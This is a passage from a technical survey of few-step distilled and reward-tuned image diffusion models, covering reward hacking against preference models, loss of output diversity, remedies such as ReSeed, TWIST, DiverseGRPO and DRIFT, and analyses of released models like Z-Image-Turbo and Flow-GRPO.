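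The choice of checkpoints, by contrast, probably makes CRD's lead in the unseen scores smaller than it would be at equal training. AWM and DiffusionNFT hacked the reward within the training budget, so Zhu and colleagues report earlier checkpoints for them, where the damage was smaller.

### The missing comparison with search

No published study appears to plot a held-out metric against the trained reward for both live search and a student trained on its selected samples, or to make such a plot by round of search and training. Kang and colleagues come closest to a plot by round, showing how prompt alignment and diversity change as the trained reward rises. But they compare only training methods, so their curves can't show whether search would have done less damage at the same reward. Yan and colleagues also compare methods, using 12 other metrics at a matched aesthetic score, but they don't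 include live search.

Zhu and colleagues generated much of the data needed for such a comparison. They plotted SD3.5-M's GenEval score under best-of-n, which rose roughly with the logarithm of $n$, and concluded that training can match or exceed search without the extra computation per image. But they scored the selected images only on GenEval. Scoring them with ImageReward too would have given a curve for inference-time search to compare with CRD.

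The closest existing comparison is between DAV-KL, the student, and DAS, a live search. DAV-KL had a slightly higher ImageReward at a similar aesthetic score. This is evidence against the idea that distillation always makes reward hacking worse, but it covers only one pair of methods, and DAV-KL didn't learn from DAS.

To test this directly, a developer could use one generator and one reward, train three rounds of best-of-4, and compare the rounds with live best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 respectively, which a perfect student would match. If the held-out scores agree, the student has only inherited the reward hacking that an equally strong search would produce. If the student's scores are lower at the same trained reward, errors in training have made the reward hacking worse. The developer could then test for new exploits by searching the base model, with a much larger $n$, for images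 like the student's worst ones.

The choice of held-out metric is just as important, because preference models such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward can share blind spots. When Zhu and colleagues trained on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together, DiffusionNFT got an ImageReward of 1.46 and CRD got 1.35. DiffusionNFT got only 0.63 when GenEval was the reward. Its images may have improved, or the new training rewards may only have moved them towards features that ImageReward also favours. Blind human ratings would help distinguish the two, but few papers collect them, and those that do usually compare finished models at different reward levels.

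Zhu and colleagues measured text accuracy on prompts that ask for written text, but measured preferences on DrawBench. Their preference scores therefore measure damage to other kinds of image, and could be unaffected by blank backgrounds that appear only when the user asks for writing.

MIRA's experiments and the LoRA tuning of SANA-Sprint show that reward hacking can occur both in live search and when a reward is used to tune the weights. Only a comparison of the two at equal reward can show how much hacking, if any, distillation adds.

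### Where the remedies act

| Point of action | Examples | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Importance weights that correct for drift; rewarding only some denoising steps | Amplification, when the weights cancel earlier rounds |
| Target | Several encoders or reward models; a better reward | Inherited and new exploits that the added rewards penalize |
| Anchor | A KL penalty to the base model; continued distillation | Amplification and movement towards images the base model rarely makes |
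| Stopping rule | Held-out FID; a fixed number of updates | All three, if the metric registers the damage |

Correcting the selection weights, as Denker and colleagues do, stops the tilt from growing with each round but doesn't remove the exploit, because even a single tilt favours overrated images. Choosing which steps to reward is harder to recommend while the three explanations of timing conflict.

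Changing the target is the only one of these remedies that can stop an exploit from being rewarded. If a second reward model gives garish colours a low score, the garish image may no longer have the highest total. The benefit depends on the models having different weaknesses, and some other bad image can still score highest when their scores are added.

The anchor has the best experimental support, from the two versions of Flow-GRPO. It can fail if it is too weak or if the rest of the method follows the reward too closely. SEIKO had a KL penalty and still ended with an ImageReward of −1.69. A stronger anchor slows learning and limits legitimate improvements, as DAV-KL's lower aesthetic score illustrates.

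A stopping rule needs no change to the training loss, but it works only with a metric that gets worse when the images do. HPSv2 would not have revealed the problem in Hyper-SD. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used FID, which doesn't depend on a preference model but measures a whole set of images, so it could miss a failure confined to a few prompts. A developer could also have people compare images generated from the same prompts and starting noises at successive checkpoints, which makes a spreading palette or a disappearing background easier to notice.

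## Loss of diversity in distilled image generators

A distilled model can lose variety even when each picture it makes is good. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 256 images of "a photo of a couch and a horse" from Qwen-Image, which takes 50 steps, with 256 from its few-step student, Qwen-Lightning, for the same prompt. The student's images were sharp but looked much more alike.

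Three training choices can reduce a student's diversity: the guidance scale it copies, the distillation loss, and any reward added to that loss. Fast models often combine all three, so comparing a released student with its teacher doesn't show which one reduced diversity. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one choice at a time.

### Why narrow models are harder to search

Best-of-n works only if the candidates differ. Suppose a teacher's rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while its student's have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The student's images are better on average, but the best of four averages 1.03 for the teacher and 1.01 for the student, and the best of 50 averages 2.25 for the teacher and 1.62 for the student.

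Wang and colleagues measured this effect with pass@k, a metric from code generation. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ images for a prompt passes an automatic check. If a model passes on prompt $x$ with probability $q(x)$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1 - q(x))^k\big]$$

If one successful image is enough for a prompt to count as solved, a model that always succeeds on 70 percent of prompts and always fails on the rest scores 0.70 no matter how many images it generates per prompt. A model that succeeds half the time on every prompt scores 0.50 with one image per prompt and 0.94 with four.

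They compared five released students with their multi-step teachers on four benchmarks, generating 256 images per prompt. Every student was ahead with one image, but the teacher overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of images grew. On GenAI-Bench, which tests how well images follow instructions, four of the pairs gave these results:

| Teacher and student | Images at which the teacher overtakes | Prompts the teacher never solved | Prompts the student never solved |
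|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Large and Turbo | 8 | 8.2% | 14.4% |
| Sana and Sana-Sprint | 8 | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-Image and Lightning | 4 | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| Z-Image and Turbo | 8 | 7.0% | 17.8% |

A checker that sometimes passes bad images could distort these results, because more images mean more chances for a mistake. Wang and colleagues tested for this by scoring images against the wrong prompts, and the GenAI-Bench checker passed none of 2,108 mismatched pairs. When the test required two successful images instead of one, each teacher overtook its student at no more than twice as many images.

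The comparison is at equal numbers of images, not equal compute. A student that needs a tenth as many network evaluations per image could generate 80 images with the evaluations the teacher uses for eight, so searching the student may still be better when compute is limited. The drawback appears in long searches, where the student still fails on 14 to 18 percent of prompts after 256 attempts.

Students can also lose variety on prompts that they always solve. On three such prompts, the images from SD3.5-Large were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart in CLIP's feature space as those from its Turbo student. A user would have less to choose from in a batch of Turbo images, even though both models get perfect benchmark scores on these prompts.

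### The guidance scale

Wang and colleagues first varied the guidance scale on SD3.5-Large without distillation (a scale of 1 means no guidance). They scored the images on GenEval2, which uses a visual question-answering model to check each requirement in the prompt. A scale of 7 scored highest with one image per prompt. With a few more images, a scale of 3.5 scored higher than 7, and with enough images, so did the unguided model.

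Stronger guidance made success more uneven across prompts. The model solved more prompts reliably, but there were also more prompts it never solved. In five of six combinations of model and benchmark, a guidance scale of 7 left more prompts completely unsolved than a scale of 1. Moderate guidance doesn't always have this drawback, since FLUX.1-dev at a scale of 3.5 stayed ahead on GenEval2 for every number of images tested.

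A student that copies guided predictions also copies this loss of variety, as Jensen and Sadat's adapters did. One remedy is to reward variety during guidance distillation. *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (Cideron et al., 2024) does this with the text-to-music model MusicLM. One part of its training objective teaches the model to reproduce guided predictions without guidance. The other uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for generating different clips from the same prompt.

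They also averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models, one aimed at quality and the other at diversity. A developer can set the balance after training by changing each model's share of the average, but more diversity still lowers quality somewhat. MusicLM generates a sequence of audio tokens and is not a diffusion model, so the results are only indirect evidence about images.

### The distillation objective

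Wang and colleagues then isolated the effect of the loss function. They distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step architecture three times, with the same training images and a different loss each time:

- **DMD2** combines distribution matching with an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell the student's images from real ones and the student learns to fool it.
- **ADD** (adversarial diffusion distillation) uses an adversarial loss without distribution matching.
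- **MeanFlow** trains the student to predict the teacher's average velocity over a stretch of the sampling path, so that one long step ends where many short ones would.

FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance scale as an input to the network, so Wang and colleagues call it embedded guidance. All three students used a scale of 3.5, and DMD2 was also run at 1.0 and 7.0. Each checkpoint generated 128 images per GenEval2 prompt. The table shows results for the students after 4,500 training iterations.

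| Loss | Embedded guidance | Best-of-k score compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | 3.5 | Ahead throughout, up to 64 images |
| ADD | 3.5 | Ahead up to 16 images, behind at 32 and 64 |
| DMD2 | 1.0 | Ahead, but by less as the number of images grows |
| DMD2 | 3.5 | Ahead with few images, behind with many |
| DMD2 | 7.0 | Behind from 8 images, by more than 11 points at 64 |

With the guidance scale fixed at 3.5, the loss function made a clear difference. DMD2's best-of-64 score rose early in training and then fell, while its images for each prompt became more alike. MeanFlow's score kept improving, and the variety of its images hardly changed. The variety of ADD's images was also fairly stable, but it stayed well below the teacher's.

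Guidance makes DMD2's decline worse but isn't its only cause. Even at a guidance scale of 1.0, the best-of-64 score fell after its peak and the images became less varied, though the decline was faster at higher scales. At every scale, an earlier DMD2 checkpoint would have been better for search than the final one, so developers should track a best-of-many score during training as well as single-image quality.

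The experiment doesn't prove that distribution matching alone causes the loss of diversity. Reverse KL is a plausible cause because it only weakly penalizes the student for missing parts of the teacher's range, but DMD2 also uses an adversarial loss, and ADD lost coverage when trained with only an adversarial loss. Testing DMD2 without its adversarial loss would help separate the two effects. The study also used only one teacher and one training set.

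In *SenseFlow*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the adversarial part of DMD2 on SDXL, replacing its discriminator, the network that tells real images from generated ones, with one built on large pretrained vision models. ImageReward rose from 0.93 to 0.97 and HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.300, but FID measured against the teacher's images worsened from 15.0 to 18.6. They suggest that the discriminator favours certain kinds of image and reduces variety elsewhere, which they consider an acceptable trade-off. Differences in image quality could also explain part of the change in FID.

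Consistency distillation seems to preserve coverage better, but the evidence from released models is weaker. LCM-SDXL, a consistency student, was the only one of the five released students to stay ahead of its teacher on all four benchmarks. For single images, however, Ge and colleagues measured a lower GenEval score for LCM-SDXL (0.50) than for SDXL (0.55). The student's lead may therefore depend on how each model was set up.

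Better coverage can also come with worse individual images. In Ge and colleagues' tests, LCM-SDXL had an ImageReward of 0.57, compared with 0.93 for the DMD2 student. In Wang and colleagues' video experiments, a consistency student's visual quality was lower than its teacher's at every sample count, although its prompt-matching scores tended to catch up. MeanFlow's result on FLUX.1-dev suggests that this tradeoff is avoidable, at least on GenEval2, which mostly measures prompt following.

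### Repairing the first step

In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point during sampling where a student loses diversity. They took a four-step DMD student of SD3-Medium and replaced only its first step with the seven short teacher steps that cover the same interval.

Diversity here is one minus the average cosine similarity between images of the same prompt, using features from DINOv3, an image-recognition network. The replacement raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312. Replacing only the first step gave 91 percent of the gain from replacing more steps. Evidently, the student's later steps can still produce varied images if the first step gives them varied starting points.

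The result is higher than the full teacher's diversity of 0.269, so it doesn't show perfect recovery of the teacher's distribution. The measure counts any visible difference between images, including flaws.

*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) had already turned this idea into a sampling method. The base model takes the first step, when the layout is forming, and the student finishes the image. This requires no training, but the developer has to keep both models available.

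Tang and colleagues instead trained the student to imitate the teacher's first step. Their method, ReSeed, adds a small vector of constants to the output of each transformer block and freezes everything else. The vectors are active only in the first step. For a starting noise $z$, the training target is the teacher's average velocity over that interval:

$$\bar v = \frac{x_{t_1}^{\text{teacher}} - z}{t_1 - t_0}$$

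Here $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the beginning and end of the interval, and $x_{t_1}^{\text{teacher}}$ is the noisy image that the teacher reaches. The loss is the squared distance between this velocity and the student's. If the student's output is close to the teacher's for every starting noise, the difference between its outputs for any two noises must also be close to the teacher's.

For SD3-Medium, ReSeed trained 72,192 parameters, about 0.004 percent of the model, on 7,600 prompt-noise pairs. It raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.294, improved FID from 37.4 to 33.5, and added less than half a percent to the time per image. In a four-step student of FLUX.1-dev trained by Ge and colleagues, diversity rose from 0.158 to 0.234, close to the teacher's 0.242.

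Tang and colleagues also varied the teacher's guidance scale when they computed the training target:

| Teacher's guidance scale | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 diversity | 0.313 | 0.306 | 0.299 | 0.295 | 0.287 |
| PickScore | 22.32 | 22.38 | 22.43 | 22.45 | 22.47 |

More guidance modestly raises preference scores and reduces variety. Even at a guidance scale of 10, the repaired student is much more varied than the original one. The test probably understates the effect of guidance on a whole model, because the student was always distilled from a teacher at scale 7 and only the target for its first step changed. Tang and colleagues' usual setting also turns guidance off for the four noisiest of the seven teacher steps in that interval, so the scale affects only the other three.

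The repair lowers some quality scores. On SD3-Medium, PickScore fell by 0.7 percent and HPSv2 by 1.5 percent. Distillation had raised the student's HPSv2 score above its teacher's, and the repair reversed only part of that gain. The loss is clearer on CLIPScore, where the student already scored below the teacher and fell slightly further. Developers can adjust the balance between diversity and quality after training by scaling the added constants. Scaling them to 1.5 times their trained size raises diversity to 0.319 but lowers PickScore from 22.47 to 22.30.

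ReSeed had larger drawbacks on video. It raised the diversity of a four-step student of Wan2.1 from 0.337 to 0.429, but the student's score for amount of motion fell from 0.53 to 0.33, and its text alignment fell by about 2 percent. The teacher's motion score was 0.37, so the drop could mean that the student became more like its teacher, but it doesn't show that the motion improved.

### Changing the starting noise

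A noise refiner can also be trained for variety rather than higher reward. *TWIST* (Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye, 2026) puts a small network in front of a frozen few-step student and trains it to make the student's images for a prompt vary in the same ways as the teacher's.

The network changes only the low frequencies of the noise. It rotates them without changing their length, so the noise remains about as likely under a Gaussian distribution. Training then works as follows:

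1. Generate a set of images for one prompt with the teacher and another set with the student.
2. Turn both sets into features with DINOv2, and find the main directions $v_m$ in which each set varies and the amount of variation $\lambda_m$ along each.
3. Adjust the noise network to reduce the difference between the two sets.

The main part of the loss, with $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher, is

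$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_m \big(\lambda_m^S - \lambda_m^T\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \hat\lambda_m^T\,\big|\langle v_m^S, v_m^T\rangle\big|$$

The first sum matches the amounts of variation. The second matches their directions, giving more weight, $\hat\lambda_m^T$, to the teacher's main directions. Without the second sum, recall on SDXL-Turbo rose further (0.235 rather than 0.164), but ImageReward was lower (0.563 rather than 0.690). Spreading the images out is therefore easier than spreading them in directions that preserve quality.

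Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues compared TWIST with Gandikota and Bau's method on student models distilled from SDXL. Recall here is the share of the teacher's images for a prompt that fall within the range of the student's images. The teacher itself scores 0.83 for recall and 0.66 for ImageReward.

| Student | Method | Recall | ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | None | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
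| | Teacher's first step | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| | TWIST | 0.16 | 0.69 | About 0.06 |
| | TWIST with selection | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SDXL-Lightning | None | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| | Teacher's first step | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| | TWIST | 0.54 | 0.65 | About 0.51 |
| | TWIST with selection | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.29 |

Using the teacher for the first step restores far more variety than TWIST alone, but it also lowers ImageReward more, to below even the teacher's score. The student probably handles the teacher's intermediate images less well than its own. On a one-step DMD2 student, TWIST raised recall from 0.21 to 0.33 and lowered ImageReward from 0.79 to 0.67.

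The strongest results in the table come from adding a search that generates several hundred candidates per prompt, then keeps 32 that are both varied and high-scoring under HPSv2. This brings back much of the computation that distillation was supposed to remove, increasing the time per image about ninefold on SDXL-Turbo. The main comparison doesn't include the same selection on the unmodified student, so readers can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from TWIST.

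### How rewards narrow the output

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, argue that scoring images one at a time is enough to drive a model towards a single kind of image. Suppose the images for a prompt fall into several kinds, with shares $w_k$ and average rewards $\bar r_k$. They describe training by

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

A kind of image with an above-average reward becomes more common, which raises the average that the other kinds must exceed to grow. If two kinds start with equal shares and average rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better one is 148 times as common by $t = 50$. This process is a continuous version of repeated exponential weighting, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

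*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) explains why a KL penalty may not prevent the collapse. Training estimates the penalty from images the current model generates, so once a kind of image stops appearing in those samples, the training signal does not bring it back.

The paper that proposes DRIFT measures the loss of variety on SD3.5-M, with PickScore as the reward and without few-step distillation. DreamSim diversity is the average visual distance between images according to a model of human similarity judgements. Recall is measured relative to the base model, and the reward is rescaled to between 0 and 1.

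| Training | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

GRPO removed 42 percent of the base model's DreamSim diversity. The KL penalty recovered only a small part of that loss, though a stronger penalty might have recovered more. The experiment didn't use a few-step distillation objective, so the loss can't come from one.

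### Rewarding variety

DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for unusual images. For each prompt, it groups the $N$ generated images by visual similarity and gives every image in a group of size $n_k$ a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$. In a batch of 16, an image in a group of its own gets a bonus factor of 4, while one in a group of 15 gets 1.03. The larger bonus for rarer kinds of image counteracts the growth of the most common kind.

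DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual KL penalty for a denoising step is divided by the variance of the noise added there, so it is weakest in the early steps, where the variance is largest. But Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about two thirds of the variety. The method therefore removes the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, so that it doesn't restrict reward optimization in the later ones.

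On SD3.5-M trained with PickScore, this achieved a DreamSim diversity of 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, with no loss in PickScore and a slightly higher ImageReward (1.40 against 1.37). Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of that baseline because it slowed training, so the gain over a baseline with an ordinary KL penalty could be smaller. Their bonus also relies on DreamSim, so DreamSim is a less independent measure of diversity here.

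The DRIFT experiments include the missing comparison between DiverseGRPO and GRPO with a KL penalty, and the results are mixed. DiverseGRPO does better on every measure in the table above. When HPSv2 is the reward, however, its reward is higher but its recall is lower (0.074 against 0.090), as is its Vendi score (31.5 against 35.7), which measures the effective number of distinct images.

DRIFT tries to preserve variety in three ways:

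- It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a closely matched half. This removes outliers that would otherwise have a large effect on the update.
- It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps, so that the model sees more variation in its inputs.
- It gives each finished image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, with a cap so that strange, low-quality images can't earn too much.

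Liu and colleagues present a theorem that the bonus leaves the best possible model unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which the bonus for a full sampling run depends on the final image. The bonus therefore changes the total that training maximizes, and it must do so to favour a varied model over one that repeats its highest-scoring image.

DRIFT had the highest reward and DreamSim diversity of the trained models in the table. Its main measured drawback is the extra computation needed to generate twice as many images and compare them. But the table reports the same reward used for training, so the effect on held-out preference scores is unclear. DRIFT also trains on DreamSim distances. Diversity improved on the other measures too, but a recall of 0.17 means that most of the base model's range is still missing.

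## Observations of released distilled and reward-tuned models

Researchers trained most of the students described so far to test their own methods, often using small models or narrow sets of prompts. Outsiders can examine released models to see what happens at full scale. But developers usually change several things between a base model and its fast or reward-tuned version, and they may not publish enough detail to separate the effects, so a difference between two released models rarely has one clear cause.

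### What developers disclose

Z-Image-Turbo, a model with 6 billion parameters, has one of the fuller public records. Alibaba's Z-Image Team (2025), in *Z-Image*, describes how it combined guidance, step distillation and rewards after pre-training:

1. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen images deliberately narrowed the model's output towards high quality. The resulting model needs about 100 network evaluations per image with classifier-free guidance.
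2. Decoupled DMD reduced this to eight evaluations. Ordinary DMD had blurred fine detail and shifted colours. The new version gives the guidance and distribution-matching terms separate schedules for adding noise.
3. DMDR added a reward to the distillation, with distribution matching as the safeguard against reward hacking.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the student on pairs of correct and incorrect images for text rendering and object counting. A vision-language model proposed the pairs and people checked them.
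5. GRPO then raised a combined score for realism, looks and instruction following.

The team's account of these stages omits the teacher's guidance scale, the strength of the rewards and the number of updates. It also illustrates the intermediate models only with sample images, so readers can compare scores only for the two ends of the process:

| Test | Z-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| OneIG (English), prompt alignment | 0.881 | 0.840 |
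| OneIG (English), diversity | 0.194 | 0.139 |
| OneIG (Chinese), diversity | 0.243 | 0.134 |
| GenEval, overall | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| GenEval, attribution | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| DPG-Bench | 88.14 | 84.86 |

Tongyi-MAI calls Turbo's lower overall score on OneIG, a benchmark with five equally weighted parts, a marginal decrease. Lower diversity scores account for 61 percent of that decrease in English and 78 percent in Chinese. The developers acknowledge the loss of diversity in the model card for *Z-Image*, which lists diversity as "High" for Z-Image and "Low" for Turbo, and visual quality as "High" for Z-Image and "Very High" for Turbo.

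DPO trained the student specifically to count objects, yet Turbo counts no better than its teacher. Without the intermediate results, we cannot tell whether distillation damaged counting and DPO repaired it, or whether DPO had little effect.

The Z-Image Team also writes that Turbo often looks better than its 100-step teacher, but supports this with sample images. In a public arena where people vote on pairs of images, Turbo ranked eighth overall and first among open models. Those votes compared it with other companies' models, which differ in size, data and architecture. The team's comparison with FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, has the same problem. Annotators rated Z-Image better on 46 percent of 222 samples and worse on 13 percent, but the comparison doesn't show how FLUX.2 was distilled or tuned.

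Some details of older models are available from the people who run them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *ProxySearch*, list these settings for three pairs:

| Larger model | Network passes per image | Fast companion | Companion's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 50, with guidance built in | FLUX.1 [schnell] | LADD |
| SD3.5-Large | 56, for 28 guided steps | SD3.5-Large-Turbo | ADD |
| SDXL | 100, for 50 guided steps | SDXL-Turbo | ADD |

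LADD (latent adversarial diffusion distillation) is a version of ADD that works on the compressed form of the image. Many search experiments use FLUX.1 [dev] as their base model, so their "base" scores already include the benefit of guidance.

### New ability or more frequent successes

Flow-GRPO released its tuned versions of SD3.5-M and its training prompts, which makes these models easier to study. One version raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Training could have made the base model's good images more frequent, in which case inference-time search on the base model could find the same images. Training could also have enabled the model to solve prompts that the base model almost never solves.

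Zhang and Liu (*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, 2026) distinguished between the two possibilities for each skill. They generated 32 images per model for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, using the same starting noises and a deterministic sampler for both models. None of the prompts appears in Flow-GRPO's training set. An image passed only if it contained exactly the requested number of objects, which is stricter than the official rule and lowers the base model's score to 0.51.

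| Skill | Success with one image, base → tuned | Prompts solved within 32 images, base → tuned | Base images needed to match one tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 8 |
| Colour | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 → 0.94 | 0.69 → 1.00 | More than 128 |
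| Attribution | 0.37 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 31 |

On the first four skills, the base model already solved almost every prompt within 32 attempts, so training mainly made success more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 position prompts. The tuned model solved all 31, with an average success rate of 93 percent per image, which they call unlocking. Attribution shows some of both, though it counts as sharpening under the official rule.

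Best-of-8 on the base model, using the same checker, is a more useful comparison than the overall figure of 31 base images, which doesn't describe any individual skill. Best-of-8 recovers only 41 percent of the training gain on position, but 90 percent on the other five skills.

Even the position results don't prove that training created an ability from nothing. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 base images per prompt, 11 position prompts remained unsolved, and the tuned model succeeded on them 92 percent of the time. But 128 failures only make it likely that the success rate is below 2.3 percent. If the base model's rate were 1 percent, a perfect student could reach 92 percent after four rounds of best-of-4 training, because four rounds are equivalent to best-of-256.

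Two other observations suggest that more than this happened. On the 31 difficult prompts, the base model often drew both objects but arranged them correctly only 5 percent of the time when it did. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The tuned model arranged the objects correctly 98 percent of the time. Its success on position prompts also hardly depended on how often the base model had succeeded:

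| Base successes in 32 images | 0 | 1–2 | 3–8 | 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned success rate, position | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Tuned success rate, other five skills | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Zhang and Liu consider this their best evidence for unlocking. However, position prompts made up 41 percent of the training samples, so heavier training might have brought them all close to the maximum regardless of where they started. They acknowledge that they can't use the released model to separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the kind of failure.

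They explain unlocking by the weights that all prompts share. Flow-GRPO learns from groups of 24 images of the same prompt. If one image in 100 succeeds, 79 percent of such groups contain no success, and those groups can't teach the model the correct arrangement. Success on another prompt can still help. For a small update of size $\eta$ on prompt $c$, the log-probability of a sampling run $\tau'$ for a different prompt changes by about

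$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau')^\top\,\nabla_\theta J(c)$$

where $J(c)$ is the average reward on $c$. If both prompts fail for the same reason, such as the model ignoring the word "left", the two gradients point in similar directions and both prompts improve. This is a plausible account, but Zhang and Liu did not measure the gradients.

They trained their own model on position prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object. After 26,000 images, the model had improved only as much as the base model would with one or two extra attempts. After 78,000, the success rate had risen from 17 to 53 percent for pairs of objects used in the training prompts, and from 17 to 40 percent for pairs of objects left out of them. On prompts that the base model had never solved, the rates were 45 percent for the objects used in training and 14 percent for the others. Another 17,000 images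 brought no improvement. In this single run, the model seems to have first learned to position particular objects, and only part of that learning carried over to others.

The released model's images of the same prompt also became more alike. Their average distance in DINOv2 features fell from 0.36 to 0.24, with the largest fall on position prompts. But the model solved more prompts within 32 attempts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, step-distilled students solved fewer prompts than their teachers when allowed many attempts. A model can lose visual variety and still solve more prompts if the reward measures whether images match the prompts.

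The same object detector provided both the training reward and the pass/fail results, and some "failures" are disagreements with its labels. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear. A version of Flow-GRPO trained without a KL penalty draws the animal and passes every time. But its images all have the same pale background, and its success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the version with the penalty.

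A third released version, trained to render text, shows both effects within one skill. On 200 new prompts, its success rate with one image rose from 19 to 64 percent, and the share of prompts solved within 32 images rose from 79 to 97 percent.

### Do teachers and students rank noises alike?

A student can match its teacher's average quality but turn the same starting noise into a quite different picture. Kim and Lee measured how well released students preserve the teacher's response to noise. They generated images from 32 noises for each of 100 prompts, using the full teacher and one step of the student. They ranked the noises by each model's scores and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

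| Score | FLUX.1 | SD3.5-Large | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Colour temperature | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Edge density | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ImageReward | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A noise that gives a bright image with the student will probably give a fairly bright one with the teacher, but one that makes the student follow the prompt well is hardly more likely than any other to do so with the teacher. Running the FLUX.1 and SD3.5-Large students for four steps made little difference, as the correlations for the three learned scores stayed below 0.16.

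The brightness ranking appears after one step of the undistilled teacher, with correlations of 0.68 for FLUX.1 and 0.91 for SD3.5-Large. It doesn't come from the raw noise, whose statistics predict nothing about the finished image. On FLUX.1, the distilled student agrees with the teacher on finer features better than a single teacher step does, with a correlation for sharpness of 0.42 compared with 0.20.

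These results suggest that a search over the student's images is a poor substitute for a search over the teacher's. On FLUX.1, choosing the best of 32 noises by the ImageReward of the student's images raised the teacher's ImageReward from 0.24 to 0.46. Choosing by the teacher's images raised it to 1.23, so choosing by the student's achieved only 22 percent of the possible gain. The same mismatch may explain why Golden Noise's refiner for SDXL barely helped SDXL-Turbo.

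Kim and Lee tested only students trained with adversarial and distribution-matching losses. Progressive and consistency distillation, which aim to reproduce the teacher's image from the same noise, might preserve more. The FLUX.1 result also depends on treating FLUX.1 [dev] as the teacher of FLUX.1 [schnell]. If [schnell] was distilled from another model, comparing the two models provides weaker evidence about what distillation preserves.

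The search method ProxySearch uses the student only to compare noises on properties that the student ranks well. A user supplies a prompt and a target, such as a particular brightness and contrast. The student generates an image from each of 64 noises in one step, and the program keeps the eight noises whose images come closest to the target. The teacher then generates full images from those eight, and a reward model selects the best one.

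On FLUX.1 with GenEval as the reward, this method reduced the average distance from the target to 0.233, compared with 0.302 when choosing among eight of the teacher's images by reward alone. The GenEval score stayed about the same (82.5 against 81.6), and generation took about 24 percent longer. In smaller tests, the images also moved closer to the target, but GenEval fell by 4 points on SD3.5-Large and 2 points on SDXL. The method is useful for controlling an image's overall look, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to search for images that fit the prompt.

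Reward training can weaken the agreement further. When Kim and Lee used a version of SD3.5-M tuned on PickScore as the teacher, most correlations for image statistics fell by 0.14 to 0.23. With a version tuned for text rendering, the correlations stayed within about 0.06 of those for the original model. A student distilled before its teacher's reward training may therefore be a worse guide to the teacher afterwards.

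### Searching among similar images

Live search also depends on how varied the larger model's images are. In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found that newer, larger models produce less varied images from the same prompt. They attribute this to large-scale training concentrating a model's output on a narrow range of likely images. Comparisons between released models can't confirm that cause, because FLUX.1 [dev], their main test model, has built-in guidance, which also narrows the output.

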